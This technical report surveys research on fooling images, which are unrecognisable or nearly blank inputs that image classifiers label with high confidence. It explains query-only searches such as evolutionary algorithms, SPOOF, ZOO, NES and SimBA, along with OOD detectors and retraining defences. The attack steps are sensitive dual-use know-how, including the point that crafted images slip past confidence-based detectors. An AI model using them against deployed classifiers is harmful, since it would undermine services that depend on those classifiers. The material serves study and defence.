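# Finding inputs far from the training data that a classifier gets confidently wrong, using queries alone

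## Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and query access

An image classifier gives a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list. It can put nearly all of that probability on one class even when the picture resembles nothing in its training data. Anyone who can submit inputs and read the outputs can search for such pictures without knowing how the classifier works internally. Research on the problem dates from 2014 and covers the searches and attempts to explain and prevent their success.

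In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a completely black image and changed single pixels at random, keeping each change that raised the probability of a class they had picked beforehand, such as a fountain or a safety pin. They tested ViT-B/16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Across all 1,000 classes, the median probability that ViT-B/16 gives the chosen class is 99.61%, even though about 96% of the pixels in the finished images are still black.

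### How a classifier arrives at 99%

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. With three classes and logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the first probability is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)). Confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

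Take an imaginary classifier for cats, dogs and trucks, and give it a blurry photo of a cat and then a photo of an airplane:

| Class | Logit, cat photo | Probability | Logit, airplane photo | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 66.5% | −3 | 99.7% |
| Dog | 1 | 24.5% | −9 | 0.2% |
| Truck | 0 | 9.0% | −10 | 0.1% |

For the cat photo, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. They total 11.11, so the confidence is 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. Every logit for the airplane is lower than any logit for the cat, yet the confidence is far higher because only the gaps between logits affect the result. Adding 100 to all three logits would change nothing. The softmax divides by the total, so the three shares sum to one whatever the picture shows, with no share set aside for "none of these". The closest a three-class model can come to that answer is an even split of 33.3% each, and nothing in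 ordinary training pushes it toward that split for pictures unlike those it was trained on.

Confidence measures how far one listed class outscores the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. Conversely, many ImageNet photographs contain several objects from the class list, and classifiers give them low confidence even though they come from the training distribution. One would instead like to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data near an input and not from noise in the labels.

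### Two failures under one name

Researchers use "adversarial example" for two kinds of input, and Gal and Smith (2018) include both in their definition in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. The first is an input far from the training data that the model still classifies with high probability. The second is a valid input plus a small perturbation, where the model gives high probability to one class before the change and to a different class after it. For a two-class model, Gal and Smith suggest 90% as the threshold for "high".

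A photograph that changes label after an invisible edit belongs to the second part. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) covers only this kind of case, because it describes adversarial examples as modified samples that resemble an original. A nearly black canvas has no original, so it falls outside that description. Gupta and colleagues consider a confident label on such a canvas in some respects the more severe failure, since the image has little or no content of the class at any stage of the search. That is a fair point about what the classifier has learned, but how much harm follows depends a good deal on whether a person ever looks at the input.

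What counts as "wrong" depends on whether the input has a correct label. Some unfamiliar inputs do. A cartoon of a cat should still be labeled a cat, even by a classifier trained only on photographs. Others, like the airplane above, have no correct label on the classifier's list. Gal and Smith object to an earlier robustness proof because it assumed a correct class for every possible input, including blank images. Every label for a blank image is equally unfounded, so the mistake is being confident in any of them.

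In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) took small photographs that a classifier labelled correctly and altered them heavily, using the classifier's gradients (how its output responds to each pixel) to keep the label the same. The photographs become coloured noise, yet the classifier still gives the original label with a confidence of about 1.0. Measured against the original labels, it is 100% accurate, and its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, is about zero. It is hard to call this a success, because people can no longer tell what the pictures show.

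### Four meanings of "far"

The first part of the definition depends on the word "far", which has at least four meanings in this literature.

The simplest measure of distance between two images is pixel distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. It is a poor guide to how different the images look. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that, for networks that try to reproduce their input, a shift of one pixel is enough to make a perfect reconstruction score badly. Borji's experiments show the same weakness. He compared his altered photographs with copies of the originals to which he had added random noise, keeping both at the same pixel distance from the original. At a distance of 8, a separately trained network still recognised 64% of the altered photographs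 but only 15% of the noisy ones.

A second option is to measure distance in a network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is how far an input's features lie from the average for the nearest class, scaled by how much features normally vary in each direction. This can detect differences that pixel distance misses, but it misses differences the network didn't learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' features landed among the cats' because nothing in the training task required the network to separate the two.

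Human recognition is a third standard, and it can contradict feature distance. Borji ran a pilot with five volunteers on images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. At a pixel distance of 1, the volunteers named 88% of the altered images correctly, about the same as the 85% for unaltered ones. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance flagged all of those altered images as foreign. At a distance of 16, the volunteers named only 8% correctly and chose "cannot tell" in 83% of trials. The 8% figure is based on only 12 judgements and has an error bar from 0 to 25%, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

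The fourth meaning is probability density. A generative model learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new examples, and some versions can also compute how densely that distribution covers a given input. These models can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, although one would expect the opposite. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned higher density to the house numbers, at 2.389 bits per dimension, than to unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, at 3.464 (a lower figure means a higher density).

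Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced much of this to visual simplicity. Their Glow model gave its highest densities to images of one flat colour. The density also rose as they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, until a single colour remained. If this holds for larger images, an all-black image counts as extremely familiar by this measure. According to *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026), the pattern persists in diffusion models and appears even in how models rank images within the CIFAR-10 test set.

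An input can have high density and still be unfamiliar, for a statistical reason that coin flips illustrate. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is flipped a thousand times, the single most probable sequence is all heads, but nobody will ever see it because real sequences have about 600 heads. Statisticians call these ordinary outcomes the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that familiar inputs belong to the typical set and need not be where density is highest. Another defect of density, which Li and colleagues stress, is that it depends on the choice of coordinates. Re-encoding the same images on a different brightness scale can change how they rank by density.

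A claim that an input is far from the training data means little without a stated measure of distance. Fooling images, which a classifier labels with high confidence, count as far because people cannot recognise them. Automatic defences cannot use human recognition, so they must rely on the other three measures.

### What the attacker can see

NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read predictions, like a customer of an online prediction service. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

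With score-based black-box access, the attacker receives class probabilities or logits, and so can detect even a slight improvement after each query. With label-only access, usually called decision-based in the literature, the attacker receives just the top class. This is a serious handicap when looking for confident mistakes, because the attacker can't distinguish a label at 51% from one at 99.9%. The pixel-by-pixel search that produced the nearly black images would have almost no information to guide it.

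An attacker can also train or download a similar model, use its gradients to craft inputs, and hope that they transfer to the target. Small perturbations often transfer, but Borji's heavily altered images mostly do not, at least on complex data. A second classifier kept the label for about 97% of them on handwritten digits, 36% on CIFAR-10 and only 10% on ImageNet photographs. High confidence on an unrecognisable picture seems largely specific to the individual model, which makes direct queries more valuable to an attacker looking for such pictures.

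Queries take time and money and may attract attention, so papers set a query budget. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) states the usual rule that the attacker may choose each query based on earlier answers, up to a limit Q. Estimates of a realistic Q vary widely. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the strongest score-based attacks at dozens of queries and label-only attacks at thousands, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) allows for tens of thousands of near-identical queries for label-only attacks. NIST gives a typical figure of under 1,000 for recent methods.

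Those figures describe small changes to valid images. Gupta and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per image, and needed 13,700 to bring the median confidence of ViT-B/16 to 95%. Their search was very simple and their goal was harder, since they started without a valid image and pushed a chosen class close to certainty. Covering all 1,000 classes took 50 million queries. Query budgets also tend to count every query equally, an assumption that *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) questions for label-only attacks. The assumption looks doubtful here too, because a service that monitors its traffic could easily notice thousands of almost black images, each one pixel different from another.

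### Latent space

An attacker can make the search much smaller by using a generative model to produce the images. Many such models start from a short list of numbers, called the latent code, which a network called a decoder or generator expands into a full image. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each training image into a code and a decoder learns to rebuild the image from it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn random codes into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Flow models such as Glow also have latent codes, but these are as long as the image, so they do not make the search smaller.

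Gal and Smith used a VAE that describes each 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit with two numbers, so its latent space can be plotted on a plane. Codes near those of the training images decode into believable digits, codes between two groups decode into blends, and codes in the empty regions decode into garbage. Covering the plot with a 100-by-100 grid of codes takes 10,000 queries, while trying every combination of black and white for the 784 pixels would take about 10²³⁶.

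The map also allows "far" to be defined as distance from the nearest code of a training image. An attacker can choose outlying codes and query the classifier on the images they produce. Defenders have used such maps in reverse, searching for a code that reproduces a given input. According to Salehi and colleagues, GAN-based detection relies on the assumption that some code will closely reproduce a familiar input but no code will do so for an unfamiliar one.

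### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers assume that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi and colleagues call the closed-set assumption. An input from outside that distribution is out-of-distribution, or OOD. An OOD detector computes a score for each input and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold. The score can be a feature distance, a density, or the classifier's confidence. Confidence remains competitive on standard benchmarks despite the problems described above.

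The defender chooses the threshold separately. They may set it so that a fixed share of familiar inputs passes or, if they have a sample of unfamiliar inputs, tune it to a chosen error rate. FPR95 is based on the first approach. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 familiar images and the defender sets the threshold so that 950 pass. If 600 out of 1,000 unfamiliar images also pass, FPR95 is 60%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it this way, with familiar inputs as the "positives". Other papers, including Borji's, call a rejected familiar input the false positive, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with scores based on logits and found an average FPR95 above the 60% in this example.

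AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Say three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, as *SG-OIF* (2025) notes in using AUROC for the related task of finding noisy training data. Scoring Li and colleagues' dogs by feature distance gave 0.537. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Serrà and colleagues got 0.024 when they used Glow's density to detect flat-colour images.

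Both measures are averages over a fixed collection of unfamiliar inputs, usually another public dataset. An attacker does not draw from that collection, so the averages may not predict how well a detector works against one. An attacker who can make thousands of queries can still find inputs that get past a detector that misses only one unfamiliar input in a thousand. In Borji's tests, a confidence-based detector with its threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images caught 53% of house-number photographs, but none of the images he had built to keep the classifier's confidence high.

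## Evolved images that people cannot recognise (from 2014)

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced and named fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used an evolutionary algorithm to create pictures that a classifier would label with high confidence. They had hoped the pictures would look like the objects named by the labels, but most did not.

The attack targeted two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, has the wrong first choice for 42.6% of test photographs. LeNet, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, misclassifies 0.94% of test digits. The algorithm used only the class probabilities, so this was a score-based black-box attack.

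### The search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a collection of candidates, makes randomly altered copies and retains the copies that score well. Most such algorithms pursue one goal at a time, which for ImageNet would mean 1,000 separate searches. Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which runs the searches together. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain the general method with robots. The user divides all possible robots into cells by height and weight, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot in each cell. For fooling images there is one cell per class, and the score is the classifier's probability for that class. The search goes as follows:

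1. Generate a batch of random images, query the classifier on each, and store the best image found for every class.
2. Pick one of the stored images at random and make a copy with random changes.
3. Query the classifier on the copy. A single query returns the probabilities of all classes.
4. Compare the copy with the stored image for every class, and replace the stored image wherever the copy has a higher probability.
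5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the classifier knows only cats, dogs and trucks, and the stored images have reached 30% for cat, 20% for dog and 40% for truck. The algorithm alters a copy of the dog image, and the classifier gives the copy 10% for cat, 25% for dog and 65% for truck. The copy replaces both the dog image and the truck image, so altering an image stored for dog has raised the truck score by 25 points. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching and cite evidence that it works better than a separate search for each cell. It seems to have mattered less for fooling images, since Nguyen and colleagues got the same results, though less efficiently, when they evolved one class at a time.

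### Pixels and patterns

The random changes apply to an image's genome, the description from which the computer draws it. Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds.

In the direct encoding, the genome is a list of pixel values. A digit image needs 784 numbers, and a 256-by-256 colour image needs 196,608, because each pixel has a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Evolution starts from random static. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing when an image is copied, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. If the schedule is applied literally, fewer than one number per colour image changes on average after 15,000 generations, so the last quarter of a 20,000-generation run would consist largely of exact copies.

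In the indirect encoding, the genome is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. Running it at every pixel produces the image. Each CPPN draws only one image, as *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) stresses, whereas a modern image generator can draw many.

Each node in a CPPN applies a sine, sigmoid, Gaussian or linear function to its input. A Gaussian node that receives the horizontal position x, measured from the centre, computes something like exp(−x²), which is the same at x and −x, so its output is symmetric from left to right. A sine node that receives the vertical coordinate produces repeating horizontal bands. Adding the two outputs gives bands that are brightest in the middle. The search starts with networks that have no hidden nodes and adds nodes over time, so it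 tries simple patterns first. Changing one connection can alter the whole image, unlike in the direct encoding, where each number affects a single pixel.

CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used them to evolve such images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, and AlexNet's first label for an image often fitted the name its breeder had given it. If CPPNs could draw only abstract patterns, unrecognisable results would have been inevitable and much less interesting.

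### How confident the classifiers were

Evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce static images that LeNet classified as each digit with 99.99% confidence. By generation 200, LeNet's median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings. The static images look nothing like handwriting, but the patterns share some features with the digits: those for "1" tend to have vertical bars, and those for "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

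On AlexNet, the patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Static reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it did reach 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs is 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classifies correctly. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the patterns would therefore reject more than half of the real photographs.

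Nguyen and colleagues also tried a white-box method, starting from an almost uniform image and following the gradient of one class's probability until it reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable too. AlexNet could therefore be fooled by static, and the low median for static reflected evolution's failure to find such images.

The patterns were least successful at fooling AlexNet on dogs and cats, which fill a long block of ImageNet's class list. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. AlexNet had seen many dogs and cats and may have learned them better, in which case more training data would help against fooling. Or the difficulty may come from the softmax, since an image that raises the logit of one breed tends to raise those of similar breeds, and if ten breeds tie, none of them can exceed 10%. If the softmax is the cause, a longer and finer list of classes would help.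 Later results, covered at the end of this section, suggest that neither more data nor finer classes would give much protection.

### Do people recognise them?

Nguyen and colleagues described the images as totally unrecognisable to people but did not test this. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 of the evolved patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken from another image, and asked which label AlexNet had given. People were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a separate test, people also did better than chance on all eight static images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a fairly reliable guide to the machine's mistakes.

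Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found much weaker agreement. When people chose from all 48 labels, they matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half of the images. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that does look like a chain-link fence.

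Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong answers that people could choose from. One pattern that AlexNet labels "volcano" contains a glowing orange curve. With random alternatives, people can pick "volcano" from the colour alone, so they offered lighter, missile and table lamp instead. Over ten images, people's agreement with AlexNet fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with well-chosen ones, where chance was 25%. AlexNet had picked its label from 1,000 alternatives with more than 99% confidence. For the static images made against LeNet, people did no better than chance.

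People can often see which colours or textures led the classifier to its label, but they usually can't name the object from the picture alone. This seems to settle most of the dispute over the word "unrecognisable", which is accurate for most of the 2014 images and wrong for a few.

### Large regions and telling features

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results by noting that training rewards a classifier for telling the listed classes apart. This requires it to learn boundaries between classes, but not where each class ends. Every possible image therefore falls into some class's region, and in a space with nearly 200,000 dimensions that region can be far larger than the part training photographs occupy. An image deep inside the region and far from any boundary can get high confidence even if it is nowhere near a real example. Related work from the same year attributed such regions to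 the nearly linear growth of logits. Nguyen and colleagues also suggested that a model of the density of images might expose fooling images, but no such model worked at ImageNet's scale at the time.

An image can lie deep inside a class's region if it has only discriminative features, those that set the class apart from the rest. The evolved starfish has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish but no starfish shape. The baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control has a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeat the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand, AlexNet's confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been adding to it. A classifier that had learned how whole objects fit together should become less confident when an image contains far more rows of buttons than a real remote control.

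Separate runs also produced different-looking images for the same class, which suggests that each class has many features to exploit. These results fit the idea of large regions but don't measure how large they are. The discriminative features are much easier to see in the patterns than in the static, which gets equally high confidence when the search succeeds.

### Images that fool several networks

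Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether patterns evolved against one network transfer to another. They first used pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For ImageNet, the second network gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images on average, but both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6.1%. For MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

Transfer was lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Both rates are far above chance for 1,000 classes, but most of the images did not transfer.

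The heavily altered photographs that Borji made with gradients in 2026 are even more specific to one model. On ImageNet, the share that a second classifier gave the same label fell from 10% to 1% and then to zero as the photographs moved further from the originals.

Some images do transfer widely between networks. From 10,000 evolved images, Dujmović and colleagues picked 20 to which at least nine out of ten ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, gave the same label, with a median confidence of 92.61%. They excluded images that actually depicted the class. People choosing among plausible labels agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. The networks therefore share something that people do not use to recognise objects.

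Evolved images can fool several networks whose answers are averaged, even though images evolved against one network transfer poorly to others. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns directly against the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had reached an average confidence of 90% or more, and the median was 65.2%. These results are lower than for AlexNet alone, but far higher than one would expect from the transfer figures. Transfer tests use images evolved against one network, whereas this search could select for features that work on all three. The ensemble was also fairly easy to fool because CaffeNet is so similar to AlexNet.

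### Training on the mistakes

Another defence is to collect fooling images, give them their own class and train a new network on the enlarged dataset. The attacker then has to find images that the new network does not put in the extra class. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this process on MNIST, adding 6,000 fooling images at first and 1,000 in each later round, until they made up about a quarter of the training set. The defence had no lasting effect. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell to 72.5% with the fourth network but was 99.15% with the fifteenth and last. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed.

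The same approach worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterns, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class, and trained a new AlexNet. The median confidence for new patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the fooling class was the size of an ordinary class.

The new AlexNet also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images in the fooling class, though it had never seen that kind of CPPN image. It had apparently learned to spot the style of CPPN drawings, including some that people can recognise. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this is easier with photographs, which look very different from CPPN drawings, than with digits, which are also made of simple strokes. If the network did learn the style, the drop to 11.7% reflects protection against CPPN drawings, and there is little reason to expect the same protection against static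 or other kinds of unfamiliar image.

### A few pixels on a plain background

The patterns from 2014 often contain traces of the object, so one could argue that the classifier is reacting to something real. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki tried to remove all such traces in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (2020). Their sparse fooling images, which gave the 2023 journal version its title, are a single colour with a few altered pixels.

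The search used differential evolution, another method that needs only class probabilities. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and colours. To make a new candidate, the algorithm picks three existing ones, a, b and c, and computes a + 0.5 × (b − c). The new candidate replaces an old one if its image gets a higher probability for the chosen class.

With five pixels on a black background, the query-based search reached an average confidence of 99% for any of the ten classes on VGG16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. VGG16 gives a plain black image a 0% chance of being a plane, so the five pixels account for the whole increase. Other backgrounds were harder, and on blue the search never got the "car" probability above 0%, even with 125 pixels. A white-box method did produce blue images that VGG16 labels as cars, although it could alter more pixels. The query-based search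 had therefore missed images that existed, as it had with AlexNet and static.

Kumano and colleagues worked out exactly when such images exist for a linear classifier with two classes. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two classes' weights at pixel i. Black pixels have the value 0 and contribute nothing, so the gap between the logits depends only on the altered pixels. The attacker does best to set the k pixels with the largest positive δᵢ to the maximum value R. The confidence can reach M if and only if

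ln(M / (1 − M)) ≤ R × (sum of the k largest positive δᵢ).

The left side is about 2.2 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%, so reaching 99% takes only about twice the gap. If pixel values run up to 255, the weight differences at the altered pixels need to add up to only 0.0086 to reach 90%. Kumano and colleagues conclude that almost all linear classifiers can be fooled in this way. That conclusion may be too strong, because a classifier trained on values up to 255 would normally have correspondingly small weights. Still, the formula shows that a few more pixels help so much because the right side grows with every useful pixel, while the left side rises slowly until M is very close to 1.

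For deep networks, a two-dimensional plot of VGG16's features from the layer just before the logits shows the sparse images close to real images of the same class. If the features match, the last layer has to give the same answer, so the failure must happen earlier in the network. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide differences between the features.

Kumano and colleagues attribute much of the problem to max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood and so discards exact positions. On MNIST, they tested a small network with and without it, using images with five altered pixels on a black, grey or white background. With max pooling, 28 of the 30 combinations of digit and background reached at least 99% confidence. Without it, the grey and white backgrounds nearly always failed, but black still reached 100% for every digit. Max pooling therefore seems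 to worsen the problem but not to be its root cause. They also present capsule networks, which track how parts fit together, as resistant because the sparse images reached at most 21% confidence. This is weak evidence, since the capsule network's average confidence on real digits was only 20%.

Kumano and colleagues retrained the network with an added class for sparse images on black backgrounds, and repeated the attack after each of four rounds. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 19%, though it rebounded to 89% partway through. The final network correctly rejected every black-background image in a held-out test set. But when they switched to white backgrounds, 99% of the attacks succeeded.

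The method largely failed on ImageNet. Altering five pixels rarely fooled ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, and dogs and cats were again among the hardest classes. But one longer search found a grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 classifies as a centipede with 91% confidence. That search used 1,000 candidates over 30,000 rounds, about 30 million queries in total.

### The search repeated on later classifiers

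The nearly black images at the start of this report come from SPOOF, a search that Gupta and colleagues published in December 2025. They first repeated both searches from 2014 on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others. The original settings allow an average of 2,000 queries per class for patterns and 8,000 for static. On AlexNet, these settings gave medians of 90.81% for patterns and 25.89% for static, close to the 2014 results. Gupta and colleagues then raised the budget to 50,000 queries per class for both searches.

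SPOOF has the same budget but uses greedy hill climbing on a single image instead of a population. It starts with a black canvas. In each of 50,000 steps, it sets one colour channel of a random pixel to a random value between 0 and 1, and keeps the change only if the probability of the chosen class rises.

The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, followed by the mean.

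| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, original settings | 2,000 | 90.81% / 76.74% | 51.62% / 50.44% | 79.48% / 69.10% |
| Patterns, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.15% / 91.43% | 81.82% / 72.77% | 92.41% / 87.23% |
| Static, original settings | 8,000 | 25.89% / 37.83% | 28.67% / 35.02% | 95.08% / 93.49% |
| Static, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.91% / 93.76% | 79.51% / 71.52% | 99.49% / 99.13% |
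| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% / 75.42% | 98.02% / 79.53% | 99.61% / 99.41% |

The larger budget removed most of the earlier difficulty with evolving pixels directly. On AlexNet, the median for static rose from 25.89% to 99.91%, which is higher than for patterns. The larger runs also used a population of 1,000 instead of 400, so the extra queries may not explain all of the gain. Either way, the poor result from 2014 was due more to the search than to the classifier.

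ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with static and with SPOOF. Its mean confidence under SPOOF is 99.41%, so even if the 130 dog and cat classes accounted for the whole shortfall from 100%, they would still average more than 95%. Having many similar breeds among its classes evidently does not protect a classifier by itself. Max pooling cannot be the main cause of ViT-B/16's vulnerability, since the network doesn't use it. But Gupta and colleagues tested only one transformer, so it's too early to say that transformers in general are more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

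SPOOF's results vary more across classes than its medians suggest. On AlexNet its median is 96.85% but its mean is only 75.42%, because it does badly on a minority of classes and fails outright on about 11% of them. With the same number of queries, static has a higher median and a much higher mean on AlexNet. SPOOF does better than static on ResNet-50, and the two are nearly level on ViT-B/16. SPOOF's clearer advantages are speed and sparseness. It covered all 1,000 classes of AlexNet in 0.20 hours, compared with 1.92 hours for static and 73.80 hours for patterns. In the median image it changed 2.35% of the pixels for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16.

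Even 1.25% of a 224-by-224 image is about 630 pixels, many more than the five or ten that Kumano and colleagues allowed on the same architecture. This probably explains much of the difference in success on ImageNet. SPOOF also works when it starts from a white canvas, though a little more slowly, and does worst when it starts from random static.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the retraining test. They gave each classifier an extra class and fine-tuned it on 10,000 fooling images, keeping another 2,000 for validation. SPOOF then reached medians of 97.24% on AlexNet, 99.72% on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on ViT-B/16, with means of 78.42%, 82.47% and 99.99%. However, it had 150,000 queries per class, three times as many as before, so these results don't rule out an effect from retraining, which may well have made the attack need more queries.

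A more serious limitation is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so the classifier could reweight its existing features but not learn new ones. If fooling images and real photographs already look alike when they reach the last layer, as Kumano and colleagues found on VGG16, adjusting that layer can do little. In 2014, training a whole new AlexNet had cut the median for patterns to 11.7%. With only the last layer retrained, it fell from 90.81% to 83.97%. The 2025 test is therefore better evidence about retraining the last layer than about what full retraining could achieve.

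Even the simple repair worked on ResNet-50, where the median for static fell from 79.51% to 2.60% with the same budget of 50,000 queries. It did not work on ViT-B/16, where static still reached 99.95%.

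## Search methods that need only queries (from 2017)

The evolutionary searches of 2014 changed images at random and kept the improvements. From 2017, researchers developed searches that need far fewer queries. Nearly all of these searches were designed for a different task, which is to make a small change to a valid photograph so that the classifier labels it differently. Much of this work also applies to fooling images, but some steps need a photograph to start from.

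### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can estimate the gradient, which lists how strongly the score responds to each number in the input, by nudging the input and measuring the change in score. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) nudged one number at a time, up and then down, and divided the difference in score by the distance between the two nudged inputs. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) nudged all the numbers at once in random directions, a method known as natural evolution strategies (NES).

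Take an image with only two pixels, a and b, and suppose the score is F = 0.2 + 0.3a − 0.1b. The attacker doesn't know this formula. Starting from a = b = 0, they take a step of 0.1 forward and back along two directions:

| Direction | Score forward | Score back | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4 |

Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives ½ × [0.2 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1)] = (0.3, −0.1), which is the exact gradient, obtained from four queries.

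The result is exact because the score is linear and the two directions are perpendicular. NES draws its directions at random, so its estimates are right only on average. Even a bad estimate can be useful. If the attacker stopped after the first pair of probes, the estimate would be (0.2, 0.2), which has the wrong sign for b, but moving the image by that amount would still raise the score by 0.04.

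### Why the cost rises with dimension

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Estimating the gradient at a single point by probing each number up and down takes 301,056 queries, about six times SPOOF's whole query budget for one image. An attack may need hundreds of such estimates.

Rough gradient estimates make much more progress per query than exact ones. Suppose the attacker spends 50 queries on 25 random directions. The estimate then captures only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions. A step along it gains about √(25 / 150,528), or 1.3%, of what an equally long step along the true gradient would gain, but it uses about 6,000 times fewer queries. However, nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to the true gradient, which uses up the permitted distance from the original photograph.

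Another solution is to search over fewer numbers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues searched for a 32-by-32 colour pattern, which has 3,072 numbers, and enlarged it to the size of the photograph. When progress stalled, they moved to a finer pattern, because there may be no coarse pattern that succeeds. They also updated small batches of numbers instead of estimating the whole gradient first, and concentrated on parts of the image where earlier changes had been large. Searching the latent space of a generative model can reduce the number of dimensions much further.

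### Random search

An attacker can also test changes without using a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which adds a fixed amount to one colour of a random pixel. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

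On ImageNet, SimBA needed a median of 944 queries to change a photograph's label to any other class, and 7,038 to change it to a randomly chosen one. Adding smooth wave patterns instead of changing single pixels lowered these medians to 582 and 4,854, because the search had fewer dimensions. The smaller search space also excluded some solutions, so the wave version failed to reach the chosen class for about 2.5% of photographs even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version always succeeded.

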